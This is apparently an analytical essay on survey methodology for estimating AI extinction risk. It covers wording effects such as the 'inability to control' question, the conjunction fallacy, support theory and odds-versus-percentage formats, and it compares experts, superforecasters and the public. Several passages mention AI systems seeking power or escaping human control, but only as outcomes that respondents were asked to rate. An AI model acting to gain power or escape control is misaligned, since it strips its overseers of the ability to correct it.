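Even that correlation may come largely from a few safety researchers. Their average scores on all nine statements match sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, 4.71 is 33/7, and so on), so the averages probably come from seven people. Most of them had taken part in the same AI safety fellowship, which also funded the survey. The safety researchers knew the concepts because they worked on them. They also disagreed strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If these seven scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others on familiarity, they alone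 would contribute about −0.14 of the −0.23 correlation.

Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most participants knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed with much the same idea, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Some had evidently come across it under another name or worked it out for themselves.

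The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts. In ESPAI, concern also declined slightly over long careers. Together, these findings suggest that people who know how current systems work may be a little less concerned, while those who know the arguments about future systems may be a little more concerned. If a survey measured only how much people know about AI in general, it would combine these two kinds of knowledge and could show no relationship with concern.

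### Newcomers at a public talk

Surveys taken only once can't show whether learning the arguments changes anyone's estimate. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the same people twice. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who also raised counterarguments. Afterward, the audience asked questions.

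Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered matching surveys before and after. The question closely followed ESPAI's plainest question about extinction or severe disempowerment, but respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". They also chose among seven ranges instead of writing a number. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

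The change depended on how much people had previously heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining participant had heard nothing. The correlation between familiarity and the size of the change was −0.38. The fall among experts means very little because it comes from two people.

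Before the talk, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. This counts equally against the psychometric idea that unfamiliar risks seem greater and the opposite idea that people worry less when they know less about the arguments. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. People who know little about AI risk and come anyway are probably more worried than most others who know as little, which could hide a relationship that exists in the wider public.

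Newcomers to the subject started with about the same estimates as people who already knew it, but gave higher ones after the talk (the correlation between familiarity and estimate was −0.25). If the newcomers had only lacked information that the others already had, one would expect them to start lower and catch up. People who already knew the subject may have heard better objections than an hour's event had room for. The newcomers may also have been responding to a persuasive speaker, and some of that effect could wear off within weeks, but Kestin and Soares didn't survey them again.

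The study has other weaknesses as evidence of learning. It had no comparison group that attended a different talk. People who have just heard someone argue that AI will kill everyone may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Participants rated their prior familiarity only after the event, when newcomers might have realised how little they had known, or felt they had known it all along. The speaker is also one of the two people who wrote the paper.

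### Thinking, worrying and reading

In both ESPAI and Field's survey, people who knew more about the arguments were somewhat more concerned. This correlation doesn't show that thinking about AI risk makes people more worried, or that sceptics would become more concerned if they read more.

The causation could also run the other way, since someone who already finds AI frightening has more reason to read about it than someone who thinks the subject is silly. Grace and colleagues make this point about their own result. Also, a researcher who finds their first article about instrumental convergence unconvincing probably won't read ten more, so those who know the literature well will tend to be the ones who found it convincing at the start.

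Even if reading about AI catastrophe does raise concern, the strength of the arguments may not be the reason. People who are worried write most of the material, since few sceptics want to spend their careers explaining why something won't happen. A reader who works through this literature will see many arguments for danger and fewer careful replies, and would become more concerned whether or not the full set of arguments justified it.

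Random assignment could separate these explanations, because it prevents worried people from choosing what they read. Field tried this by giving each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about the dangers of advanced technology, one of them by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. In the much larger experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction did slightly raise ratings among members of the public.

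Some sceptics are familiar with the arguments, however. The XPT's superforecasters debated AI risk with specialists for months, so they must have heard the case for danger. They may have understood it less well than the specialists did, but it seems at least as likely that they understood it and disagreed.

The evidence best fits a small effect of reading on people new to the subject, combined with a good deal of self-selection among those who stay with it. If so, part of the factor of 1.9 in ESPAI would exist because worried people think more about the subject, and the effect of thinking itself would be smaller than 1.9.

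A better experiment would collect estimates from AI researchers who have given the subject little thought, then pay a random half of them to spend several days studying the strongest material from both sides. Asking everyone again six months later would show whether any change lasted. Giving some participants only the sceptical material would show whether people become more worried because they think harder or because of what they read.

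## Controllability and questions that name loss of control

Most rating studies treat lack of control as part of dread, and one of ESPAI's three extinction questions mentions it directly. Each researcher saw one of the three questions, chosen at random, so comparing the answers shows how experts respond when a question mentions loss of control.

### Three versions of one question

All three versions ask for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The plain question gives the cause as "future AI advances", and the control question gives it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question repeats the plain one but counts only the next 100 years. Grace and colleagues report these results:

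| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 |
| Plain | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |

The control question got higher answers, which is odd because, on a natural reading, every catastrophe that counts for it also counts for the plain question. If people can't control an AI and it wipes them out, an advance in AI has caused human extinction. The plain question also covers other routes, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the control question as "more specific and thus necessarily less probable".

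No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw more than one version, but the answers of randomly chosen groups should still fit together.

The 100-year question is also narrower than the plain question, and its mean was 1.8 points lower, as expected for a narrower question. Researchers as a group gave lower estimates when the question covered less time, but higher estimates when it covered fewer causes.

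### Chance and round numbers

Chance alone will make two random groups differ a little. The standard error of the difference between their means is the typical size of such a chance difference:

*standard error = √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂)*

For the control and plain questions, this gives:

- 2023: √(26²/661 + 23²/1,321) = 1.2 points, so the difference of 3.2 points is about 2.7 standard errors
- 2022: √(26.2²/162 + 22.1²/149) = 2.7 points, so the difference of 4.8 points is about 1.8 standard errors

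If the wording had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one in 2023 would occur less than 1% of the time, and one as large as in 2022 about 8% of the time. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the control median "weirdly more" than the plain one. She suggested that this might just be because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. That explanation was reasonable with about 150 answers per question, but the 2023 survey collected over six times as many and found the same pattern, so chance is now an unlikely explanation.

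Grace's point about the divide still matters for the size of the effect, because 5% and 10% are neighbouring round numbers that respondents favour. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that in 2023, 47% of those who saw the plain question answered 10% or more, compared with 51% for the control question and 41% for the 100-year question. The 4-point difference between the plain and control questions was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%, while the 6-point difference between the plain and 100-year questions left it at 5%.

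The wording also affected the higher answers. The middle half of the plain answers spans 19 points and includes the median of 5%, so it can't extend above 24%. The middle half of the control answers spans 29 points, so it must reach at least 29%. The top quarter of answers therefore starts higher for the control question, as it did in 2022.

### Why naming a cause can raise an estimate

An event that requires two things to happen can't be more likely than either of them alone. People sometimes judge it to be more likely anyway, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for it at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in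 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland.

The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, an odds ratio of 3.4 in the wrong direction. In two similar tests, one with the same forecasters and one with students, the odds ratios were 1.6 and 1.4. The odds ratio between ESPAI's medians of 10% and 5% is 2.1, which is within the range of these three results.

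The explanation is that people judge probability partly by how coherent a story is. It's hard to see why the superpowers would suddenly break off relations, but an invasion would give them a reason. Similarly, "inability to control" suggests how humanity might die, while "future AI advances" doesn't. AI Impacts offered a version of this explanation in 2022 and listed chance as another possible one.

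Tversky and Kahneman found that mentioning a cause tends to raise estimates when the cause explains the outcome, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted. The last condition is doubtful for AI researchers, because loss of control was in the news throughout 2023 and many of them probably thought of it as soon as a question mentioned extinction. But researchers who had given the subject little thought might not have.

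Support theory makes a more general claim, that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. According to *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), different descriptions of one event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, which is roughly how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of description A, when the alternative is B, is:

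*P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))*

In one experiment, one group of participants estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Another group estimated the causes separately and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attacks and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. Listing the causes apparently reminded people of deaths that the first group had overlooked.

The formula makes the odds of A equal to *s*(A)/*s*(B). If support for the alternative stays the same, an odds ratio of 2.1 means that "inability to control" brought roughly twice as much support to mind as "AI advances" did. But the effect in ESPAI is stronger than the one for causes of death, because each cause of death got a lower estimate than natural causes as a whole, while in ESPAI one part got a higher estimate than the whole. Support theory can account for this only if people answering the plain question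 largely failed to think of losing control.

Respondents might also take a question's wording as a hint about what the researchers consider likely. Tversky and Koehler checked for this by asking each person to estimate what percentage of couples have n children, where n was the last digit of that person's phone number. Respondents could not take a number chosen this way as a hint, but the estimates for the different numbers still added up to more than 100%.

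The theory implies that the probabilities people assign to an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which such pairs added up to more or less than that.

People may also average the probabilities of different routes to extinction when they should add them. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, and that the errors look like averaging. Suppose a researcher gives extinction through loss of control a 10% chance and extinction through deliberate misuse a 2% chance. The total is about 12%, but a researcher who averaged them would give AI extinction in general only 6%. ESPAI's plain question doesn't list any routes, so respondents would make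 this error only if they thought of the routes themselves.

### Other ways to read the control question

The phrase "human inability to control" can seem to presuppose that inability, much as asking whether the king's illness will cause a war implies that the king is ill. Some respondents may have assumed that humans had already lost control and estimated only the chance of extinction after that. If the chance of losing control is 20% and the chance that this leads to extinction is 40%, the correct answer is 20% × 40%, or 8%. A respondent who assumed the loss of control would answer 40%.

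This misreading could produce ESPAI's result even if few respondents made it and the rest did not react to the wording. Suppose one respondent in ten made it and answered 50% on average, while the others answered as they would have answered the plain question. The mean would rise from 16.2% to 19.6%, and the share answering 10% or more would rise from 47% to about 52%. The actual figures for the control question were 19.4% and 51%. The 50% is invented, so the close match is weak evidence that respondents misread the question.

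Tversky and Kahneman propose something similar for conjunctions that include a cause. They think people more naturally judge how likely the effect is *given* the cause than how likely both are together, and that the higher number then raises their answer. Unlike respondents who took "inability" for granted and so answered a different question, Tversky and Kahneman's respondents understood what they were asked.

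Dread is another possible explanation. In the theory that fear raises estimates of risk and anger lowers them, fear comes with a sense that nobody is in control, and the phrase "human inability to control" might evoke it. However, all three versions already mention the end of humanity, and it's hard to see how a few extra words could make that much more dreadful. Nor do ESPAI's other answers suggest that researchers find uncontrolled AI especially alarming. When they judged how much concern various scenarios deserved, fewer chose "extreme" for powerful AI systems with the wrong goals than for misinformation, authoritarian control or worsening inequality. (Those ratings mix up how likely a scenario seems with how bad it would be, so this is only weak evidence against dread.)

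Respondents may also have taken the two questions to be about different events, in which case nobody made a mistake. A researcher might regard an AI advance as technical progress and hold people responsible for what they do with it. This researcher could consistently think that "AI advances" are unlikely to cause extinction and that human failure to control AI is more likely to.

The wording may also have led respondents to picture different outcomes. Every version is about extinction *or* severe disempowerment, and Grace noted in 2025 that the two may bring different causes to mind. People who can't control advanced AI have already lost much of their power, so the control question may have made respondents think more about disempowerment. Disempowerment might well seem more likely than extinction, since it doesn't require anyone to die.

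### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could add two versions to the plain and control questions and again assign them at random. A two-step version would ask how likely it is that humans will lose control of advanced AI *and* that this will cause extinction or severe disempowerment. It would name the same cause as the control question but make clear that the loss of control might not happen. A misuse version would instead name people deliberately using AI to do harm. Misuse should seem plausible enough to ESPAI's respondents, since 73% of them thought AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern.

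| Explanation | Two-step version, compared with plain | Misuse version, compared with plain |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a plausible cause raises estimates | Higher | Higher |
| People take "inability" for granted | Not higher | Not higher |
| Losing control evokes dread | Higher | Not higher |

The dread prediction assumes that misuse is less dreadful than losing control. The researchers would have to check this by asking for dread ratings after the estimates.

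To find out whether respondents think the questions are about different events, the researchers could end by showing them the plain and control questions side by side and explaining why the control question seems narrower. Tversky and Kahneman call an answer a fallacy only if most of the people who gave it would accept, after an explanation, that they had made a real error. Respondents who still gave the control question a higher probability, and could say which catastrophes it includes that the plain one leaves out, would have understood the questions differently from the researchers.

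The experiment would need about 920 respondents per version, or nearly 3,700 for four versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.2 points if answers varied as much as ESPAI's. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents in total. Interviews would be a cheaper start. Before running ESPAI, Grace's team had people take the survey while thinking aloud, and a few dozen such interviews about the word "inability" could show whether anyone takes the failure for granted.

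The existing data could also help test whether the control wording works by reminding people of something they had overlooked. About half of the 2023 respondents answered the questions about concern, which mention powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, before reaching the extinction question at the end of the survey. If the wording works as a reminder, it should have less effect on these respondents. The answers are public, but the groups are small, so only a large difference would stand out.

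### How much of the gap this could explain

The control wording multiplied the median odds by 2.1, while the odds ratio between specialists and superforecasters in the XPT was 8.1. It would take nearly three effects of the first size, multiplied together, to produce the XPT gap. The 2.1 figure may also overstate the effect, since it depends on the jump between round numbers. The odds ratio between the two mean answers, 19.4% and 16.2%, is only about 1.2.

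Even if a mention of control doubled the specialists' odds and had no effect on superforecasters, a factor of nearly 4 would remain unexplained. Nobody has tested superforecasters on the control wording. They may be less prone to this kind of error, but the forecasters in Istanbul were also professionals, and they gave the more detailed event a higher probability.

The effect matters more when comparing surveys. If one survey asks about AI extinction in general and another asks about losing control, a median of 5% in the first and 10% in the second is no evidence that their respondents disagree.

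The control question may inflate people's estimates, or the plain question may deflate them. If support theory is right, some researchers who answered the plain question forgot about loss of control, and their answers were too low. Consistency requires only that the plain estimate be at least as high as the control estimate, which researchers could achieve by raising the first or lowering the second. Grace draws a weaker conclusion that doesn't require choosing between them. Since the median was at least 5% for every version of the question, including the narrower ones, she infers that the researchers as a group give AI extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 5% chance.

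### When control is a reason for an estimate

If people can't contain a dangerous technology, it really is more likely to cause a disaster, so a forecaster has good reason to take control into account. A simple way to write this is:

*P(extinction from AI) = P(losing control) × P(extinction if control is lost) + P(extinction from AI in other ways)*

Suppose two forecasters agree that losing control of AI would lead to extinction 15% of the time, and both consider other ways AI could cause extinction negligible. If one puts the chance of losing control at 2.5% and the other at 20%, their extinction estimates are about 0.38% and 3%, which are the XPT medians for superforecasters and AI specialists. A disagreement about control could in principle account for the whole gap, even if neither forecaster feels any dread.

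Many AI researchers hold beliefs that would support a higher estimate. ESPAI's respondents read Stuart Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Most (82%) also thought it likely or very likely that some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 will find unexpected ways to achieve goals. But the median respondent considered one of the survey's 11 traits, taking actions to gain power, less likely than not, and this was the only such trait.

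Someone who expects AI to be unpredictable but not to seek power has reason to worry about accidents, but less reason to expect a takeover. Field distinguishes people who see AI as a "controllable tool" from those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent", and the two groups disagree partly about whether AI will behave in these ways. Better evidence about how AI systems behave could change their minds, as one would expect if control is a reason for their estimates.

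Feelings about control would bias an estimate if they changed it by more than the person's own beliefs about control justify. A forecaster might, for example, think there is a 5% chance of losing control but find the idea so disturbing that they raise their final estimate. A researcher who starts and stops models every day may instead feel more in control than they are and underestimate the chance of losing it.

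Researchers could look for such a bias by asking people to estimate each part of the equation and, separately, the overall probability of extinction. If those who thought control least likely to last gave overall estimates well above what their estimates of the parts implied, feelings about control would be a plausible cause. The gap would be hard to explain as an effect of splitting up the question, because support theory predicts that people's estimates of the parts will generally add up to more than their estimate of the whole.

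## Percentages, odds and example risks

Mentioning loss of control roughly doubled the median probability that ESPAI's respondents gave for human extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger change in a survey of the public attached to the XPT, when it altered the answer format and the other risks people saw.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

When the institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median probability for human extinction by 2100 was about 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million. The odds ratio between the two medians is about 790,000, compared with 8.1 for the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters.

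Accounts of the survey differ. Grace and colleagues, who discuss the result as a caution about their own survey, say the question was about AI, while others say it was about extinction from any cause. The second description fits the 5% better, since the public's median for extinction from AI alone was 2%. One account also gives the lower median as 1 in 30 million. In every account, the answers fell by a factor of roughly a million.

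The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the result which of them lowered the estimates. Two people commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT disagreed about this. One thought that asking for odds would have a large effect even with few examples. In everyday life, people see odds mostly for tiny chances, as in a lottery, and percentages mostly for chances between 5% and 95%, as in an election forecast. The other thought that a list of very rare events would matter more, and offered a small bet on it.

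Someone in the same discussion proposed an experiment that could settle the bet. One group would answer in percentages after seeing mostly rare events, such as death from lightning (0.0003%) or a random newborn becoming US president (0.00001%). The other would answer in odds after seeing more common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or death in a car accident (1 in 100). The first group should give lower estimates if the examples matter more, and the second group should if the format matters more.

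### How examples and formats could lower an answer

The examples may have worked through anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, an odds ratio of about 2.5.

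An example of a real risk gives respondents more information than a number on a wheel. Someone who has never needed to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million can learn from the examples what such numbers mean, which helps them report what they already believe. But a respondent who reads about lightning deaths just before a question about extinction may also take the example as a hint that the researchers consider extinction about as unlikely, and change their own belief as a result.

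A percentage scale also makes small risks hard to express. Someone who thinks a risk is below 1% and prefers whole numbers can only answer 0 or 1. To distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million, a respondent has to count decimal places in percentages but only add zeros in odds.

According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a risk as lower when they read it as a percentage than as a frequency, so "5%" seems less risky than "1 in 20". A respondent who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore answer 0.1% when asked for a percentage, but 1 in a million when asked for odds, because 1 in 1,000 sounds too alarming.

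This effect is not always large or consistent. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments with weather forecasts in which the choice between frequencies and probabilities made only a small difference. In a later experiment, contrary to earlier research, people understood forecasts better as probabilities than as frequencies. However, these participants were reading weather forecasts, which rarely involve chances as small as one in a million.

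The crowding of small risks can't fully explain the XPT result. If it had affected only people who answered 1% or less, their answers would have become more varied but the median would have stayed at 5%. For the median to fall to 1 in 15 million, at least half of the respondents had to go that low, including many who would otherwise have answered 2%, 5% or more even though they could have given a lower percentage. It seems more likely that most of them had no settled estimate and took their idea of a reasonable number from the question.

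### What people mean by 0%, 1% and 50%

In June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, an event they may hardly have considered. After adjusting the results to represent the population, it estimated a mean of 26% and a median of 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and about 13% answered exactly zero.

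A journalist could use this poll to report that Americans put the risk at 26%, 15% or 1%, and each figure would have some basis. Rethink Priorities advises readers to look at the whole distribution and warns that the answers could depend heavily on the wording and response options.

It had asked a similar question a few weeks earlier with words instead of numbers. About 46% of respondents then said that AI was "not at all likely" to cause extinction within 50 years. If the two samples held similar views, some people who would call extinction "not at all likely" would also give it a probability of 10% or more. The later question covered about 27 more years, which may explain part of the mismatch but probably not all of it.

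Answers of "50%" are also hard to interpret. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people who give this answer are using "fifty-fifty" to say that they don't know, not that an event is as likely as not. If one in five of the poll's respondents answered 50% for this reason, they would contribute 10 points to the mean of 26%, and the mean for everyone else would be 20%.

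The same habit would matter less in ESPAI, at least for the median. If one in twenty AI researchers answered the plain extinction question with 50% to mean "I don't know", their answers would contribute 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%, but leaving them out would hardly change the median.

Low answers can be stock phrases too. Someone may write 1% to mean "I can't rule it out" and 0% to mean "this isn't worth considering". When people answer in odds, their usual way of saying they can't rule something out is more like "one in a million". The results of the XPT public survey may therefore partly reflect people turning the same vague opinion into two different conventional numbers, in which case neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is good evidence of what they believe.

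### Whether specialists and superforecasters would react too

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity below the announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's own participants because most of the specialists had already formed considered views, so the question was less likely to shape their answers, and because superforecasters are more used to reasoning about probabilities.

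Grace and colleagues similarly argue that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training might reduce the effect. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so showing them more examples of risks is unlikely to lower their answers radically. This second argument is weak because someone can spend years thinking about AI without ever comparing its risks with those of rare events such as lightning, and that comparison may be what lowered the public's answers.

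The commenter who suspected the odds format accepted that forecasters would react less than the public, but pointed out that an effect of a million-fold can shrink a lot and still be enormous. As an illustration, this person imagined that switching to odds would lower superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and specialists' by a factor of 10,000. Applied to the XPT medians for AI extinction, those factors give:

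- superforecasters: 0.38% / 1,000, or about 3.8 in a million
- AI specialists: 3% / 10,000, or 3 in a million

The gap between the groups would disappear. The factors are invented, and a shared format can explain a gap only if the groups react to it differently. But the example shows that this difference could be small compared with the effect on the public. A single extra factor of ten among the specialists would account for the whole gap.

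Some evidence suggests that the percentage scale didn't constrain superforecasters much. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, so at least half of them entered a percentage equal to one in a million or less. The AI specialists' median for the same date was 0.02%, which makes the odds ratio between the two medians about 200. The ratio was about 37 for 2050, with medians of 0.03% for superforecasters and 1.1% for specialists, and 8.1 for 2100.

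The gap may be widest for the nearest date because specialists are reluctant to write very small numbers. However, the same pattern would appear if specialists simply expected dangerous AI to arrive sooner, because timing matters most when the deadline is close.

XPT participants may also have been anchored, because the background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The AI specialists' median of 3% was close to that, while the superforecasters' 0.38% was far below it. Perhaps the superforecasters were better at resisting anchors, or more suspicious of a list in which many estimates came from people already worried about AI. But ESPAI's respondents gave a median of 5% when the question listed no earlier estimates, so AI researchers evidently don't need such a list to give estimates of this size.

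No one seems to have published a test of the odds-and-examples question on AI specialists or superforecasters. The LEAP panel could be used for one. If individual forecasts vary about as much as they did in the XPT, randomly splitting the 277 specialists who answered LEAP's second wave between two formats could detect an effect of roughly fourfold or more, and splitting the wave's 58 superforecasters could detect one of about eighteenfold or more. Both thresholds are tiny compared with the change among the public.

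### AI researchers' dates depend on the question

Nobody has tested AI researchers on extinction in this way, but their forecasts of when AI will reach human level do depend on the question's format. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, half the respondents estimated the probability that a milestone would be reached within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half estimated how many years it would take the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

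Experts' average forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers after 34 years when the question gave numbers of years and asked for probabilities, but after 17 years when it gave probabilities and asked for numbers of years. Asking for probabilities had also produced later dates in earlier rounds of the survey.

Converting these dates to probabilities makes them comparable with other effects. If the chance of reaching the milestone is the same every year, medians of 17 and 34 years imply probabilities of 56% and 33% that it happens within 20 years. The odds ratio between these probabilities is 2.5, slightly more than the 2.1 between the medians for ESPAI's control question and its plain extinction question. Both effects appeared among published AI researchers, so technical expertise doesn't prevent how a question is asked from affecting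 people's answers.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. This is a reasonable compromise, but an average of two biased answers is unbiased only if the biases cancel. The format matters less for trends, as long as it stays the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

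ESPAI contains an even larger discrepancy. Its combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that they would be able to automate every *occupation* until 2116. This is odd because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The gap has been more than sixty years in all three rounds of the survey.

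The difference between the answers about tasks and those about occupations may not be purely a framing effect, since the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people included physical work only when asked about occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only when automation would be feasible.

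Naming a hard job could have a large effect on its own. Support theory would predict this, since someone who has just spent a minute thinking of the hardest job to automate has plenty of evidence in mind that full automation is far away. These examples of obstacles may have worked in a similar way to the examples of rare events in the XPT public survey.

Not every comparison of formats finds an effect. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI with subjective experience (the capacity to perceive and feel) will exist. They too gave some respondents dates and asked for probabilities, and gave others probabilities and asked for dates. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference in median forecasts between the two formats (p = 0.88).

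The test compared the middles of the curves, and the answers about the end of the century fit together less well:

| Format | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates: median probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Fixed probabilities: median year for 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

When asked what year the chance of AI having experiences would reach 90%, half of the US adults named 2075 or earlier, but when asked for the chance by 2100, their median answer was only 60%. Dreksler and colleagues note that people who had to name a year couldn't answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early. This would affect the year for 90% most, since someone who sees a one-in-four chance that AI will never have experiences can't honestly name one. ESPAI's respondents also had to say when a probability would reach 90%, so some of them may have had the same problem.

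### Why a very low answer isn't automatically better

The public's answer of 1 in 15 million implies great confidence, so it may not be the more careful of their two answers, even though people gave it after seeing examples of small probabilities. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, it comes to about 1 in 1.2 billion per year. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact. If the question was about extinction from any cause, the median respondent put the combined risk from nuclear war, pandemics, AI and everything else no higher than the risk of a large asteroid impact.

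Ord and colleagues explain why such low numbers are hard to justify. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is only the probability *if the argument behind it is sound*. Write *X* for the catastrophe, *A* for the argument being sound and *¬A* for it being flawed. The probability that matters for a decision is then:

*P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)*

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is then about one in a billion, while the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The reader's total estimate should therefore be about a thousand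 times the report's, nearly all of it due to the possibility that the report is wrong.

Most arguments probably have a greater than 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Arguments about what AI will do by 2100 are surely less reliable than a typical calculation in *Nature*.

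Suppose someone has an argument that puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 15 million, but thinks there is a 1% chance the argument is wrong and would put extinction at 1% in that case. Their overall estimate should be about 1 in 10,000, which is 1,500 times higher.

For estimates of ordinary size, the correction is modest. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38% and a specialist at 3% each give a 10% chance that their own reasoning is flawed and, in that case, adopt the other's estimate:

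- superforecaster: 0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.64%
- specialist: 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 0.38% = 2.7%

The odds ratio between them falls from 8.1 to 4.4, mostly because the superforecaster's estimate rises. Extremely high estimates should fall instead. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe, but admits a 10% chance of being wrong and would say 50% in that case, should lower their estimate to about 94%.

A major limitation of the formula for AI is that it needs a probability for the catastrophe if the argument fails, which is often another small number that nobody can check. A flaw in somebody's reason for dismissing AI extinction doesn't make extinction likely. If people always used 1% for that probability, they would have to take any far-fetched disaster fairly seriously as soon as they doubted the case against it. The formula is more useful for showing that 1 in 15 million is overconfident than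 for choosing a better estimate.

There are also good reasons to distrust the 5%. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a long-known pattern in which people mostly ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once asked about them. Asking about AI extinction could therefore raise estimates of it, whatever the question's format. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low.

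### Asking about small probabilities in other ways

One remedy, suggested by Morris, is to ask forecasters whether their estimate is higher or lower than a known risk, such as being struck by lightning. A risk ladder extends this idea by arranging many known risks in order, often with each rung ten times as likely as the one below, so that people can place a new risk among them. A commenter on Morris's post proposed that forecasters first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then a number within it, which would require no knowledge of lightning.

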